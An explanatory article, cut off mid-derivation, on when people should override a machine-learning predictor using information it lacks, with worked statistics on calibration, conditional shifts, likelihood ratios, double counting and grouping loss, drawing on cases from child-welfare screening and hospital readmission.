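# When to override a machine-learning predictor using information it lacks

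## What a model's forecast means and what an override changes

A machine-learning predictor is a program that uses recorded facts about a case to estimate an unknown outcome, such as whether a borrower will default or a patient will return to hospital. Its makers fit it to past cases whose outcomes they know. Lenders, hospitals, courts, universities and welfare offices use such programs, and often a person sees the output before anyone acts on it. That person sometimes knows something about the case that the program lacks, which raises the question of whether to overrule it. The psychologist Paul Meehl studied this question at the University of Minnesota in the 1940s and 1950s, when predictions came from a printed table or a short equation.

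Since August 2016, a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, has used a program that gives most calls about possible abuse or neglect a risk score from 1 to 20, based on county records on the family. A call worker sees the score and decides whether the county should investigate. For a time, faulty database queries returned zeros where a family did have a history, so some scores were too low. The workers had not been told about the fault, but they had heard the call and could open the records themselves. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, later recalculated what the scores should have been. Among calls with a displayed score between 11 and 15, workers had referred for investigation almost 60% of the calls that had been scored too low, and only around 30% of the rest.

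### The forecast as a group average

A much cruder model makes it easier to see what the worker was disagreeing with. In the 1920s the sociologist Ernest Burgess listed 21 facts about men on parole in Illinois, such as age, type of offence and whether the man had held a job, and counted how many were favourable for each man. As *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* (Recht, 2025) recounts, one of the 68 men with at least 16 favourable facts committed another crime, as did 19 of the 25 men with fewer than five. A parole board facing a new man with three favourable facts could therefore put his risk of committing another crime at 19 in 25, or 76%.

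The 21 facts are the model's *features*, or inputs. Working out the rates from past cases is *training*, and the 76% is the *forecast*. A modern model may have hundreds of features, so hardly any two cases match exactly, and it has to combine the outcomes of similar cases instead of looking up a row in a table. Its forecast is still an estimate of how often the outcome occurs among cases with these features, which statisticians call a conditional average.

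One person can have several correct forecasts at once. *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (Grove and Meehl, 1996) illustrates this with Meehl's own chance of dying within the year. An actuary would start from the death rate for white men of 75. A damaged heart valve raises the figure, a daily five-mile walk and having quit smoking lower it, and a thickened heart muscle raises it again. Each figure is a true rate for the group it describes. An insurer who knows only Meehl's age and sex and a doctor who gives a different number can both be correct, because the doctor is describing a narrower group.

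Some psychologists objected to applying group frequencies to individuals. Gordon Allport argued in 1942 that if 80% of delinquents from broken homes reoffend, it does not follow that a particular delinquent has an 80% chance of reoffending. He certainly will or certainly won't, and anyone who knew all the causes could say which. Allport was right about complete knowledge, but nobody has it when the decision must be made, and Grove and Meehl's reply is hard to refute. They imagine a prisoner who must play Russian roulette once and can choose between a six-chamber revolver with one live round and another with five. Everyone who wants to live would choose the revolver with one round, even though there will be no second trial.

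### Why the group's rate is hard to beat

A model is *calibrated* when events to which it gives a probability of 30% happen about 30% of the time, and likewise for its other probabilities. A calibrated model can still be nearly useless, like a weather service that forecasts the yearly average chance of rain every morning. The Brier score measures more than calibration. It is the average of $(p-y)^2$ over all cases, where $p$ is the forecast probability and $y$ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if not. Lower scores are better.

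Recht uses this score to explain why formulas do so well against human judgement. The argument starts from a restriction: everyone forecasts from the same features, and two cases with identical features must get the same forecast, since nothing in the data tells them apart. So sort the cases into groups with identical features. Take one group, and let $q$ be the share of its cases in which the event happened. A forecast of $p$ costs $(1-p)^2$ in that share of the cases and $p^2$ in the others, which makes the average cost

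$$q(1-p)^2+(1-q)p^2=(p-q)^2+q(1-q).$$

The last term does not contain $p$, so the forecast cannot change it. The term before it is zero only when $p=q$. The best forecast for the group is therefore its outcome rate, and because the overall score is a weighted average over groups, using each group's rate is also best overall. The same holds for every "proper" scoring rule, meaning one that, like the Brier score, gives the best expected score when the forecast equals the true probability. For other scores, the best output may differ from $q$, but $q$ is still the only information about the group's cases that determines it.

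Suppose 100 hotline calls share every feature, and 30 of them end with a court removing the child from home. Forecasting 30% for each call gives an average squared error of 0.21. A worker who has only the same features but feels unsure, and says 50% each time, has an average error of 0.25. Another worker says 10% on half the days and 50% on the other half. Those forecasts average 30%, but their average error is also 0.25, so inconsistency adds as much error here as a steady bias.

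So no person or machine using the same data can beat the group's outcome rate on average. But $q$ is the rate among the cases being scored, which a forecaster learns only afterwards, so a trained model has to estimate it from earlier cases. Ten yes-or-no features already make 1,024 groups, as Grove and Meehl point out, and many of those groups will have too few cases for a stable rate. Recht adds that missing data and uninformative features also cause problems. A good model approaches the limit set by the proof, but the proof doesn't show that any particular model does, and a person can beat a badly built one without extra information.

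The other gap is the one that matters for overrides, because the proof does not cover a person with more data. Suppose that in 20 of the 100 calls the caller mentioned a *hidden fact*, meaning something that bears on the outcome but is not among the model's features because no county database records it. Courts remove 18 of those 20 children and 12 of the other 80. A worker who knows this can forecast 90% for the 20 and 15% for the 80, which lowers the average squared error from 0.21 to 0.12. The worker has *private information*, meaning knowledge with predictive value that the model does not use. The model's 30% was still calibrated, and it was the best forecast anyone could have made from the records, so good calibration is not evidence that a person has nothing to add.

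However, a worker who knows something the model doesn't should still be scored. Meehl granted that a clinician may notice something a table leaves out, but insisted that someone should then count how often such hunches come true. Recht accepts this logic but distrusts the set-up. Once people agree to judge forecasts by an average, that choice determines the best method (Recht calls this "metrical determinism"), and the comparison ignores anything a doctor or judge was weighing that the score leaves out. This is a fair complaint about using forecasts to settle decisions, but a much weaker objection to the forecasts themselves.

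### The record of judgement against formula

If Recht is right, a well-made formula should do at least as well as a person whenever both work from the same data. Psychologists have been testing this since the 1920s. Grove and Meehl summarise a meta-analysis of 136 studies that compared human and mechanical predictions about health or behaviour (Grove and four colleagues published it in full in 2000). They counted one side as ahead only if the margin was of practical size, roughly a hit rate of 60% against 50%. The formula was ahead in 64 studies (47%), the two were about equal in another 64 (47%), and the humans were ahead in 8 (6%). Recht gives the split as 46%, 48% and just under 6%. A later meta-analysis by Ægisdóttir and colleagues (2006) covered 48 comparisons. By Recht's account, 52% favoured statistical methods, 38% showed comparable performance and 10% favoured clinicians.

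These figures describe how often formulas won, but the typical margin was small. *Human and Algorithmic Predictions in Geopolitical Forecasting* cites a literature survey in which the statistical advantage was consistent, with a standardised difference of only 0.12. Ties were about as common as wins. Grove and Meehl count ties in the formula's favour because it is usually cheaper.

The humans also had an advantage that Recht's proof doesn't assume, because they often had more information than the formula. Grove and Meehl included studies in which both sides had the same information or one side had everything the other had and more. In most of the 136 studies the clinician had extra information, and the formula never did. Theodore Sarbin's 1943 study of college counsellors who predicted freshmen's grades is an early example. The equation used two numbers, an aptitude score and the high-school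 record. The counsellors had both, along with a preliminary interviewer's notes, a vocational-interest test, a personality inventory, further aptitude and achievement tests, an eight-page form on matters like hobbies and siblings, and their own interview with each student. They did about as well as the equation for women but worse for men, by 8% of predicted variance.

A counsellor with a thick file gains from whatever in it is informative, but loses by weighing the facts badly or inconsistently from one student to the next, like the wavering worker above. The studies report only the net result, so they can't show that extra facts are worthless. They do show that having more information was rarely enough to outperform the model, which should worry anyone whose case for overriding a model is that they have seen the whole file. They provide much less evidence about cases where a single plain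 fact settles the matter, and Meehl himself allowed that news of a broken leg should cancel a formula's forecast that someone will go to the cinema.

Most of this evidence is also old, and newer findings, at least in courts, are more mixed. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of AI in judicial decisions, covers one study in which an algorithm's simulated release decisions were better than judges' decisions and another in which a risk tool's recommendations misclassified more defendants than judges did alone.

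### Three ways of knowing more than the model

People who say they know something the model doesn't may mean quite different things, and Recht's groups help to separate them.

The model may lack a feature that a person can observe. At Georgia State University, an early-warning program flagged students at academic risk, and five specially trained advisers held 5,269 meetings with students in one arm of a randomised trial. In *Discretion in the Loop*, Schechtman, Brandon and colleagues (2025) found that the advisers' notes often mentioned money troubles, personal circumstances and career plans, none of which were in the administrative data. In Recht's terms, the program had put students in the right group, and the advisers could use this information to split that group further. Of the 20 kinds of help that advisers logged, five went to students whose later results differed from those of others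 with the same recorded features. The researchers estimate that about two in three interventions were plausibly targeted using information the model lacked.

Schechtman and colleagues say that their statistical pattern is necessary for expertise but does not prove it. The trial does not settle the question either. Graduation rose by 7% among the advised students, but they received a package of alerts, degree planning and meetings, and Georgia State was the only one of eleven participating institutions with a significant benefit.

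The Allegheny fault, by contrast, was a wrong input. The model already had an input for the family's history but received a zero there, which put the call in the wrong group. Correcting that value would have repaired the forecast without a new kind of information or a different model. Workers compensated for some of these errors and were good at spotting scores that were too low. For scores that were too high, De-Arteaga and colleagues found no such clear pattern except in the top bracket, where declining to investigate often required a supervisor's approval. Of the calls that the screen marked for mandatory investigation, workers investigated 66% overall and 57% of those that would not have been marked with correct inputs.

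Later investigations provide some evidence that the workers' judgement was sound. After visiting families in the 11-to-15 band, investigators opened a case for more than half of the underscored families and for 15% of the others. These figures cover only families whom a worker had already chosen for a visit, but they are consistent with the evidence from the earlier stage.

The world may also have changed since training, which statisticians call *distribution shift*. The features are all correct and the case is in the right group, but the group's outcome rate has changed. The Allegheny model learned from calls between April 2010 and July 2014 and went into use two years later. If the county had made it harder to remove children in 2015 (a made-up example), the forecasts would have been too high for every call. Recht notes that technology companies call this staleness and constantly retrain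 their systems, while medical risk scores can stay the same for decades although they lose their value within years. A rule change is relevant to every call, so a worker who adjusted only for the families that brought it to mind would make the outdated forecasts inconsistent as well.

### What an override changes

The remedy depends on which of these has happened. If an input is wrong, the cleanest fix is to correct it and run the model again, which leaves what the model learned unchanged. If the world has changed, the model needs *retraining*, which means fitting it again on data that include new cases or new features. Retraining changes everyone's forecasts. It can also deal with a missing feature if someone starts recording it. Grove and Meehl proposed adding to the formula the data that clinicians say they relied on where they beat it. But retraining takes time and enough recorded cases,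 and the call worker has to decide today.

An *override* is the remedy for the case at hand. A person replaces or changes the model's output for that one case and leaves the model as it was, so the next case with the same hidden fact will get the same uninformed forecast. In the European Union the power to do this is becoming a legal requirement for high-risk systems: the European Commission's *Article 14* page gives the AI Act's rule that human overseers must be able to "disregard, override or reverse" an output, and the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* has the high-risk rules apply from 2 December 2027 to the stand-alone uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as hiring and credit assessment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI inside regulated products such as medical devices. (The earlier date had been 2 August 2026 until an amendment this July, the National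 Law Review reports.)

Overriding a model can mean discarding its forecast or adjusting it, and the two are easy to confuse because they often lead to the same final decision. Grove and Meehl mocked the idea that judgement and formula can always be combined. In their example, a would-be dental student called Jones gets a good forecast from an equation, but the admissions committee expects him to struggle, and the school cannot both admit and reject him. But the committee can still combine the two in its forecast, by starting from the equation's figure and adjusting it for anything new it has learned about Jones. This keeps the information in the equation's features, though the committee has to decide how far to move the figure. If it discards the figure instead, it loses that information, and what it has learned must be strong enough evidence to make up for the loss.

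## How far a hidden fact should move the forecast

A committee that keeps the equation's figure for Jones and adjusts it for something new has to decide how large the adjustment should be. Write $X$ for the model's features, $Z$ for the hidden fact and $Y$ for the outcome, again 1 or 0. The group's outcome rate is then $E[Y\mid X]$, the average of $Y$ among cases with the features $X$. The *shift* is the difference between the best forecast with the hidden fact and the best forecast without it:

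$$\text{shift}=E[Y\mid X,Z]-E[Y\mid X].$$

Among the 100 hotline calls with a forecast of 30%, the shift was +60 percentage points for the 20 calls with the hidden fact and −15 for the other 80.

An override should aim at $E[Y\mid X,Z]$, the expected outcome given both the model's features $X$ and the private information $Z$. According to *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025), the most informative predictor for someone with private information combines that information with the model's and has to be right for both. Someone who relies on the model alone loses most when the features are uninformative and the private information completely reveals the outcome. The size of the shift therefore depends on the features as much as on the hidden fact.

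### Two patients who live alone

Suppose a hospital uses a model to forecast whether a patient will be readmitted within 30 days. Of patients who live alone, 40% are readmitted, compared with 20% of the others. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume these rates are the same for all patients in each group, whatever their age, diagnosis or other features. The model has no input for living arrangements, but the inputs it does have are correlated with them, since an 85-year-old widow is more likely to live alone than a married man of 40.

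The risk is 40% for patients who live alone and 20% for those who don't. Among patients with the same features as patient A, 10% live alone, so the best forecast for A is $0.1\times40\%+0.9\times20\%=22\%$. Among patients with patient B's features, 90% live alone, and the same calculation gives 38%. A nurse then asks both patients about their homes. Learning that a patient lives alone should raise the forecast to 40%, an increase of 18 points for A and 2 for B. Learning that a patient lives with others should lower it to 20%, a decrease of 2 points for A and 18 for B.

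| Patient | Chance of living alone, given the features | Forecast | Shift if the patient lives alone | Shift if not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 22% | +18 points | −2 points |
| B | 90% | 38% | +2 points | −18 points |

Living alone should raise the forecast by 18 points for A but only 2 for B. If a nurse knows that living alone adds 20 points to the risk and adds them to both forecasts, A's rises to 42%, which is almost right, but B's rises to 58%, which is less accurate than the forecast she started with.

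### What the fact has to add

The general rule behind the table takes two lines to derive. Suppose that each unit of the hidden fact changes the expected outcome by the same amount $\beta$ in every case, so that the best forecast with everything known is $g(X)+\beta Z$, where $g(X)$ is whatever the features contribute. Averaging over cases with the same features leaves $g(X)$ as it is and turns $Z$ into its average, which gives $E[Y\mid X]=g(X)+\beta E[Z\mid X]$. Subtract that from the full forecast, and

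$$\text{shift}=\beta\,(Z-E[Z\mid X]).$$

For A, $\beta$ is 20 points, $Z$ is 1 and $E[Z\mid X]$ is 0.1, so the shift is 18 points. The rule also works when $Z$ is a quantity. If each earlier hospital stay abroad adds three points to the risk, and patients with the same features average 0.5 such stays, learning that a patient has had two should raise the forecast by $3\times(2-0.5)=4.5$ points.

Because the two factors are multiplied, the hidden fact should move the forecast only if neither is zero. The fact must be surprising given the features, which B's living alone hardly was. It must also make a difference among cases that share those features, and a fact that looks important in the population at large can easily make no difference among them.

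Living alone adds little to a forecast that already accounts for a patient's medical history. *Social disparities in unplanned 30-day readmission rates after hospital discharge* (Zumbrunn, Bachmann and colleagues, 2022) covers 62,109 patients in Switzerland with chronic conditions, of whom 3.4% had an unplanned readmission within 30 days. Among patients alike in age, sex, language, education and insurance, the odds of readmission (the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't) were 23% higher for those living alone. The difference fell to 10% after adjusting for diagnosis, other illnesses and recent hospital stays, and to 8%, too small to distinguish from chance, after also adjusting for length of stay. For someone whose risk would be 3.4% in a shared household, odds 8% higher mean a risk of about 3.7%. A Swiss nurse working beside a model with all those features would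 therefore have a $\beta$ of a fraction of a point, compared with 20 points for the made-up patients above, and the shift would be small however surprising the fact was.

A comparison across the whole population can even point the wrong way. *Living Alone and Homelessness as Predictors of 30-Day Potentially Preventable Hospital Readmission* (LaWall, Wu and colleagues, 2019) examined 21,274 hospitalisations at two hospitals in Hawaii. Homeless people made up 14.1% of the patients who had a preventable readmission and 11.1% of those who did not, a statistically significant difference. But the homeless patients were also sicker, and 76% of them had four or more additional conditions, compared with 62% of the rest. After controls for illness and other factors, the estimated odds of a preventable readmission were 13% lower for homeless patients than for others. Living alone was slightly less common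 among the readmitted patients, but after the same controls it was associated with 17% higher odds. Neither adjusted figure was statistically significant, so the data do not show that homelessness protects anyone. On these data, though, a social worker who had correctly noticed that homeless patients return more often would have had no good reason to raise the forecast of a model that already accounted for how ill they were.

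### When a feature changes what the fact means

So far $\beta$ has been the same for everyone. Often it depends on the features, which statisticians call an *interaction*. Imagine a patient C who, like A, has a 10% chance of living alone, but whose records show that a nurse visits every day. Among such patients, 25% of those who live alone come back and 20% of the others. The forecast is 20.5%, and learning that C lives alone should raise it by 4.5 points, a quarter of the shift for A, although the surprise is just as great. The formula needs only a small change:

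$$\text{shift}=\beta(X)\,(Z-E[Z\mid X]),$$

where $\beta(X)$ is the difference that the fact makes among cases with the features $X$. For a yes-or-no fact this version is exact and no longer depends on any assumption about straight lines.

When a hidden fact interacts with another variable, it can lower the forecast in some cases and raise it in others. Zumbrunn and colleagues found that patients with private or semi-private hospital insurance, a rough sign of higher income, had a lower risk of readmission overall. Compared with patients on basic insurance, their odds of readmission were 27% lower among patients with back problems but 33% higher among those with heart failure. If these estimates are right, learning that a patient has such insurance should lower the forecast for back problems and raise it for heart failure. The researchers suspect that insurance class is a poor guide to wealth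 among older people, and the heart-failure patients had an average age of 78. The reversal could also be due to chance, because the uncertainty interval for heart failure runs from 1% to 74% higher odds and the study made many such comparisons.

Living alone also seems to matter more for people with heart disease. In the Swiss data, it raised their odds of readmission by 17% after adjustment for illness and length of stay. A meta-analysis, *Association of living alone with clinical outcomes in patients with heart failure*, reports that patients living alone were hospitalised in the first 30 days at 1.78 times the rate of those living with others (interval 1.09 to 2.89). Over a year or more, the ratio falls to 1.14. These estimates all show a higher risk, but they differ widely in its size. Experienced staff may well know about interactions that a simple model leaves out. But "it's different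 for this kind of patient" can also justify almost any adjustment, so someone who relies on it should be able to say which feature makes the difference and roughly how much.

### Updating the odds

Adding points works badly near the ends of the scale, since a forecast of 95% has no room for another 20. For yes-or-no outcomes, Bayes' rule avoids the problem by multiplying odds:

$$\frac{P(Y=1\mid X,Z)}{P(Y=0\mid X,Z)}=\frac{P(Y=1\mid X)}{P(Y=0\mid X)}\times\frac{P(Z\mid X,Y=1)}{P(Z\mid X,Y=0)}.$$

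The first fraction on the right is the model's forecast, expressed as odds. The second is the *likelihood ratio*, which is how common the hidden fact is among cases where the event happened, divided by how common it is among cases where it didn't. Both parts of the ratio are conditional on $X$, so the comparison has to be among cases with the same features.

Out of 100 patients like A, 22 return, and four of them live alone. Of the 78 who don't return, six live alone. The likelihood ratio for living alone is therefore $\tfrac{4}{22}\div\tfrac{6}{78}$, or 2.36. Multiplying the model's odds of 22 to 78, or 0.28, by this ratio gives odds of 0.67, which is a probability of 40%. Out of 100 patients like B, 38 return, and 36 of them live alone. Of the 62 who don't return, 54 live alone. The likelihood ratio is only 1.09, which raises the probability of return from 38% to 40%.

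Now suppose the nurse hasn't considered A's or B's features and knows only the hospital's overall figures. If patients like A and patients like B are equally common, 40 out of every 60 readmitted patients live alone, as do 60 out of every 140 patients who are not readmitted, a likelihood ratio of 1.56. Applying this ratio to the model's forecasts gives 30% for A and 49% for B, when both should be 40%. B's forecast is too high because the nurse has adjusted for evidence that the model's forecast already reflects, an error called *double counting*. A's is too low because living alone is rare among patients like A and is stronger evidence of readmission for them than the overall ratio implies.

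The mistake can be much larger when the evidence is strong. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a disease that affects one person in 1,000. A doctor and an AI system each flag 70% of the sick and 1% of the healthy. One flag raises the probability of disease to 6.5%, and two flags raise it to 83.1%. The 83.1% is correct only if the flags are conditionally independent, meaning that among the sick, knowing one flag doesn't help predict the other, and likewise among the healthy. The flags may be close to independent if the doctor sees the patient at the bedside. If the doctor has read the same X-ray as the AI and reacts to the same shadow in it, the doctor's flag has a likelihood ratio of 1 once the AI's is known, and the probability stays at 6.5%. Most real pairs fall between these extremes. Amin and colleagues therefore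 split one signal into a part that the other already predicts and an "innovation" that it doesn't. This is the same division as between $E[Z\mid X]$ and the surprise $Z-E[Z\mid X]$.

Even with good records, the right likelihood ratio is hard to estimate. In *Improving prediction models with new markers*, Nieboer, Vergouwe and colleagues (2016) started with a calculator that estimates a man's chance of a positive biopsy for prostate cancer from a blood test, the size of the prostate and a physical examination. They added a newer blood marker using data from one of five European sites, each with 108 to 446 men, and tested the result at the other four. With the marker, the chance that the calculator ranked a random man with cancer above a random man without it rose from 0.69 to about 0.74. But calculating a likelihood ratio conditional on all three existing features required estimating ten numbers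 from that small sample, and the resulting forecasts were too extreme. Their calibration slope, which is 1 when forecasts are spread correctly and lower when they are too far apart, averaged 0.61, compared with 0.77 for the calculator without the marker. A cruder version, which kept the calculator's score as a single number and added one term for the marker, averaged 0.96, although its results varied widely from site to site.

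A nurse has no such data set, only a few dozen remembered patients, few of whom shared this patient's features. If hundreds of records lead to overreaction, memory probably does too. The cruder version, which starts from the model's number and makes one modest correction, looks safer.

### Why the shifts cancel out

In the table of patients, A's large upward shift applies to 10 people in 100 and the small downward one to the other 90. Ten times 18 equals 90 times two, so the shifts add up to zero. B's shifts do the same in reverse, and those of the hotline calls cancel out too. It happens every time. Averaging the shift over all cases with the same features gives

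$$E\big[\,E[Y\mid X,Z]-E[Y\mid X]\;\big|\;X\,\big]=E[Y\mid X]-E[Y\mid X]=0,$$

because the rates of the subgroups, weighted by their sizes, must average out to the rate of the whole group. Probability textbooks call this the law of iterated expectations. LessWrong's *Conservation of Expected Evidence* draws attention to the sizes as well as the directions: a small chance of strong evidence one way has to be balanced by a large chance of weak evidence the other way.

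The same reasoning applies to a real model if it is calibrated. Among all cases with the same forecast, correct adjustments must average zero, whatever hidden facts people discover. If the model also gives the true rate for each set of features, they also average zero within each set. Someone who looks at every case and always adjusts upward is therefore claiming that the model is miscalibrated, not reporting private information about individuals. They may be right, but the claim is about the whole group, so anyone with the past outcomes can check it without knowing the hidden facts.

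Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay on the same rule, on Read the Sequences, gives an example from Friedrich Spee, a priest who heard the confessions of accused witches. Fleeing on hearing of the accusation counted as proof of a woman's guilt, and so did staying, because the devil had supposedly detained her. If both answers to a question would raise the estimate, the estimate should have been higher before anyone asked.

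Kartik, Lee and Suen (2020) prove in *Information Validates the Prior* that when two people start from different estimates, each can expect new information to move the other's estimate towards their own, though neither can expect it to move their own in a particular direction. Suppose a model predicts that a patient will stay in hospital for six days and a nurse expects eight. In the simplest case, an updated estimate is a weighted average of the old estimate and the new evidence. If the weights are equal, the nurse expects a test result to bring the model's estimate up to seven. Under the model's forecast, the expected result would bring hers down to seven. So a nurse who is confident, before looking, that the next fact will push the forecast up already disagrees with the model.

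The shifts average to zero whatever their size, so we square them before averaging to measure what the hidden fact is worth. For patients like A, the average squared shift is $0.1\times0.18^2+0.9\times0.02^2=0.0036$, which is exactly how much the Brier score improves if someone always asks about living arrangements. For patients like B it is also 0.0036. The fact would be worth the most, 0.01, for patients whose features make living alone a coin toss, although no single answer would move their forecasts by more than 10 points. A rare fact can move one forecast much further and still barely improve the average score. Similarly, Austin and Steyerberg (2012), in *Predictive accuracy of risk factors and markers*, found in simulations that a new risk factor improved a model more when the factor was common and strongly related to the outcome, and less when the model was already accurate.

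Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, use the same identity to test whether people who revise their estimates repeatedly do so rationally. If they do, their squared movements add up, on average, to the fall in uncertainty, measured as $p(1-p)$. A case worker whose first estimate for a family is 40% starts with an uncertainty of 0.24, so her squared movements should total no more than 0.24 on average. If she moves to 60% and back to 40% on alternate weeks, the squares of ten revisions add up to 0.40. That could be bad luck with one family, but if her cases usually look like this, she is reacting to noise.

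### How many exceptions a forecast allows

The zero average also limits how often a confident forecast can be badly wrong about individual cases. Take all the cases to which a calibrated model gives a probability of $p$, and let $s$ be the share of them whose true rate, once the hidden fact is known, is $r$ or less, where $r$ is below $p$. The remaining cases cannot have a rate above 100%. Since all the rates together must average $p$,

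$$p\le s\,r+(1-s)\times1,\qquad\text{and so}\qquad s\le\frac{1-p}{1-r}.$$

Suppose a lender's model gives a group of applicants a 75% chance of repaying. If the model is calibrated, at most half of them can have a true chance of 50% or less, and at most a quarter can be certain to default. With a forecast of 90%, those limits fall to a fifth and a tenth. If a loan officer gives two out of three applicants in the 75% group a 50% chance or less, either the officer is wrong about some of them or the model is miscalibrated.

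The limit is generous because a hidden fact reaches it only by making every other case certain. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) gives an example that reaches it exactly. A judge knows that 70% of defendants are innocent, and convicts whenever guilt is at least as likely as innocence. A prosecutor must report everything an investigation finds but may choose what to investigate. The prosecutor wins the most convictions with a test that implicates every guilty defendant and three in seven of the innocent. It implicates 60% of all defendants, half of them guilty, and clears the other 40% for certain. With $p=70\%$ for innocence and $r=50\%$, the formula gives $0.3/0.5$, also 60%. Kamenica and Gentzkow also prove that any spread of probabilities that averages to the original probability can arise from some piece of information, so calibration alone cannot give a tighter limit.

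Knowledge of the subject can tighten this limit. If no hidden fact could make any applicant more than 90% certain to repay, the 1 in the derivation becomes 0.9, and the largest possible share of the 75% group at even odds or worse falls from a half to $0.15/0.40$, or 37.5%. For upward corrections, at most $p/r$ of the cases to which a calibrated model gives probability $p$ can have a true probability of $r$ or more. If the model gives a 5% chance of some harm, for example, at most one in ten of those cases can have a true risk of 50% or more.

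### When nobody mentions the fact

People tend to notice when a fact is present, but its absence should move the forecast too, because the shifts have to balance. Patient B's forecast should fall by 18 points when it turns out that B shares a home, and the forecasts for the 80 hotline calls in which the caller mentioned nothing unusual should drop from 30% to 15%. Suppose the office raises the 20 alarming calls to 90% but leaves the other 80 at 30% because nothing came up. Its forecasts are now miscalibrated overall, averaging 42% when only 30% of the children will be removed, even though every change a worker made was correct.

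For the same reason, a specialist who sees only the cases in which something bad has come to light can be right to raise the forecast every time. The forecasts for the cases she isn't sent should then be lowered, but in most organisations no one is responsible for doing this.

The more likely staff are to record a fact when it is true, the more a missing note should move the forecast. Suppose nurses write "lives alone" in the notes of half the patients who do, and never in anyone else's. Of 100 patients like B, 45 have the note. The 55 without it include another 45 who live alone, so the group's risk is 36.4%, and a missing note should lower the forecast by 1.6 points instead of the 18 that a clear "no" would justify. If nobody ever asks, a missing note is not evidence either way. At the Hawaiian hospitals, nurses asked every patient about living arrangements on admission, and case managers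 had to fill in any gaps. But LaWall and colleagues identified homeless patients by searching free-text fields for the word "homeless", so the absence of that label is much weaker evidence than the absence of a record of living alone.

### When the model is badly fitted

The shift starts from the best forecast that the features allow, and a real model may not produce it. If its output is $f(X)$, the correct override is

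$$E[Y\mid X,Z]-f(X)=\text{shift}+\big(E[Y\mid X]-f(X)\big).$$

The part in brackets is the model's own error, which is unrelated to the hidden fact. This error may not average zero, so consistently adjusting forecasts upward can still be right. The limit on exceptions also depends on the model being well calibrated. Suppose a lender's model gives a group of borrowers a 75% chance of repaying, but only 60% do, perhaps because the economy has changed since training. Up to 80% of that group could then have even or worse odds of repaying.

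A model can pass a calibration check and still have such errors. For example, the hospital's model might ignore patients' features and give everyone 30%. With equal numbers of patients like A and like B, exactly 30% come back, so the model is perfectly calibrated. But learning that B lives alone should now raise the forecast by 10 points instead of two, and a nurse on a ward full of patients like B should raise her forecasts by eight points on average. The shifts still cancel out across all patients with a 30% forecast, but no longer among patients with B's features.

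In *Beyond calibration*, Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux (2022) call this kind of error *grouping loss*. In their example, a calibrated model gives a group of people a 60% risk of cancer, when some of them are certain to have it and the others have a 20% risk. The two subgroups must be equally large, which puts the example exactly at the limit on exceptions. They estimate a lower bound on the loss by dividing cases with the same score into regions according to their features and comparing the regions' outcome rates. They found grouping loss in widely used image and language networks, most notably where the new data differed from the training data.

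For someone deciding whether to override, grouping loss makes private information look more valuable than it is. In the hospital that gives everyone 30%, a nurse who asks about living arrangements and adjusts correctly lowers the average squared error by 0.01. If the model used its features well, the same questions would lower it by only 0.0036. The other 0.0064 comes from information already in the hospital's records. Refitting the model would recover that improvement for every patient without anyone asking.

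## How a model can reflect a fact it was never given

Suppose a football team wins 60% of its matches at full strength and 40% when a key player is injured, which happens in half of its matches. A model fitted to the team's past results, without injury data, gives it a 50% chance of winning the next match. News that a key striker is injured should lower that to 40%. A supporter who knows how much injuries matter might subtract the full 20-percentage-point difference and get 30%. This is too low because half of the past results came from matches with a key player injured, so the forecast already includes half of that difference.

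Even if nothing in the data hints at injuries, every forecast includes their average effect, because the training outcomes include injuries at their usual frequency, or *base rate*. If the model also uses the team's recent results, they can serve as a *proxy*, a feature that carries information about a hidden fact because the two are correlated. Suppose that a key player is missing in 80% of the matches after a bad month and in 20% of those after a good month, and that form makes no difference otherwise. The model's forecast is then 44% after a bad month and 56% after a good one. News that the player is injured should lower either forecast to 40%, a drop of 4 points after a bad month and 16 after a good one. In practice the date of the injury matters too, because recent results reflect the absence of a striker who has been out for six weeks but not of one who was injured in training this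 morning.

In the shift formula, $\beta(Z-E[Z\mid X])$, base rates and proxies both affect the shift through the term $E[Z\mid X]$. The base rate is the average of this term over all cases, and the proxies move it above or below that average in individual cases.

Correcting for a base rate can make a large difference in medicine. Downie, Joo and colleagues (2026), in *Prognostic value of PREVENT, PCE, and social determinants of health*, studied 1,998 people in Baltimore who had no cardiovascular disease at the start. PREVENT is an American equation that estimates ten-year cardiovascular risk from age, blood pressure, cholesterol and other clinical facts. Among people with the same PREVENT risk, the unemployed died of cardiovascular disease at 3.39 times the rate of the employed (interval 1.80 to 6.40). The unemployed made up 40% of the group, so if someone with a job has a risk of $r$, and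 we treat the ratio of rates as a ratio of risks, the average risk is $0.6r+0.4\times3.39r$, or $1.96r$. A 3% forecast should therefore fall to 1.5% for a person with a job and rise to 5.2% for a person without one, whereas multiplying the 3% by 3.39 would give more than 10%.

The base rate in this calculation has to come from the population the forecast is calibrated to. Downie and colleagues first recalibrated PREVENT to the Baltimore group, where unemployment was high. Without that step, the 40% would have been the wrong figure.

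### What a regression does with a missing variable

A small regression shows exactly where the hidden fact goes. Suppose a patient's stay in hospital, $y$ days, depends on $x$, the number of chronic illnesses on record, and on $z$, the number of everyday tasks such as washing or cooking that the patient can't manage alone:

$$y=x+2z.$$

Nobody records $z$. Patients with more illnesses tend to need more help, and $z$ averages $0.5x$. A model fitted on $x$ alone learns the average stay for each value of $x$, which is

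$$E[y\mid x]=x+2E[z\mid x]=x+2(0.5x)=2x.$$

So the model learns the coefficient 2, although an extra illness by itself adds only one day.

For a patient with two illnesses, the forecast is four days. If a nurse finds that the patient needs help with one task, the right answer is $2+2\times1=4$, and the forecast needs no change. If the patient needs help with three tasks, the right answer is $2+2\times3=8$. A nurse who knows that each task adds two days, and so adds six days to the forecast, gets 10. Her answer would be two days too high for any number of tasks, because the forecast already includes two days for the help that such patients usually need. For a patient with six illnesses, the forecast includes six days for this help, so her answer would be six days too high. Adding the whole effect therefore causes larger errors for patients with more recorded illnesses.

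For the general case, let $y=bx+cz$ plus noise that is unrelated to $x$. Least squares, the usual way to fit a line, gives the slope

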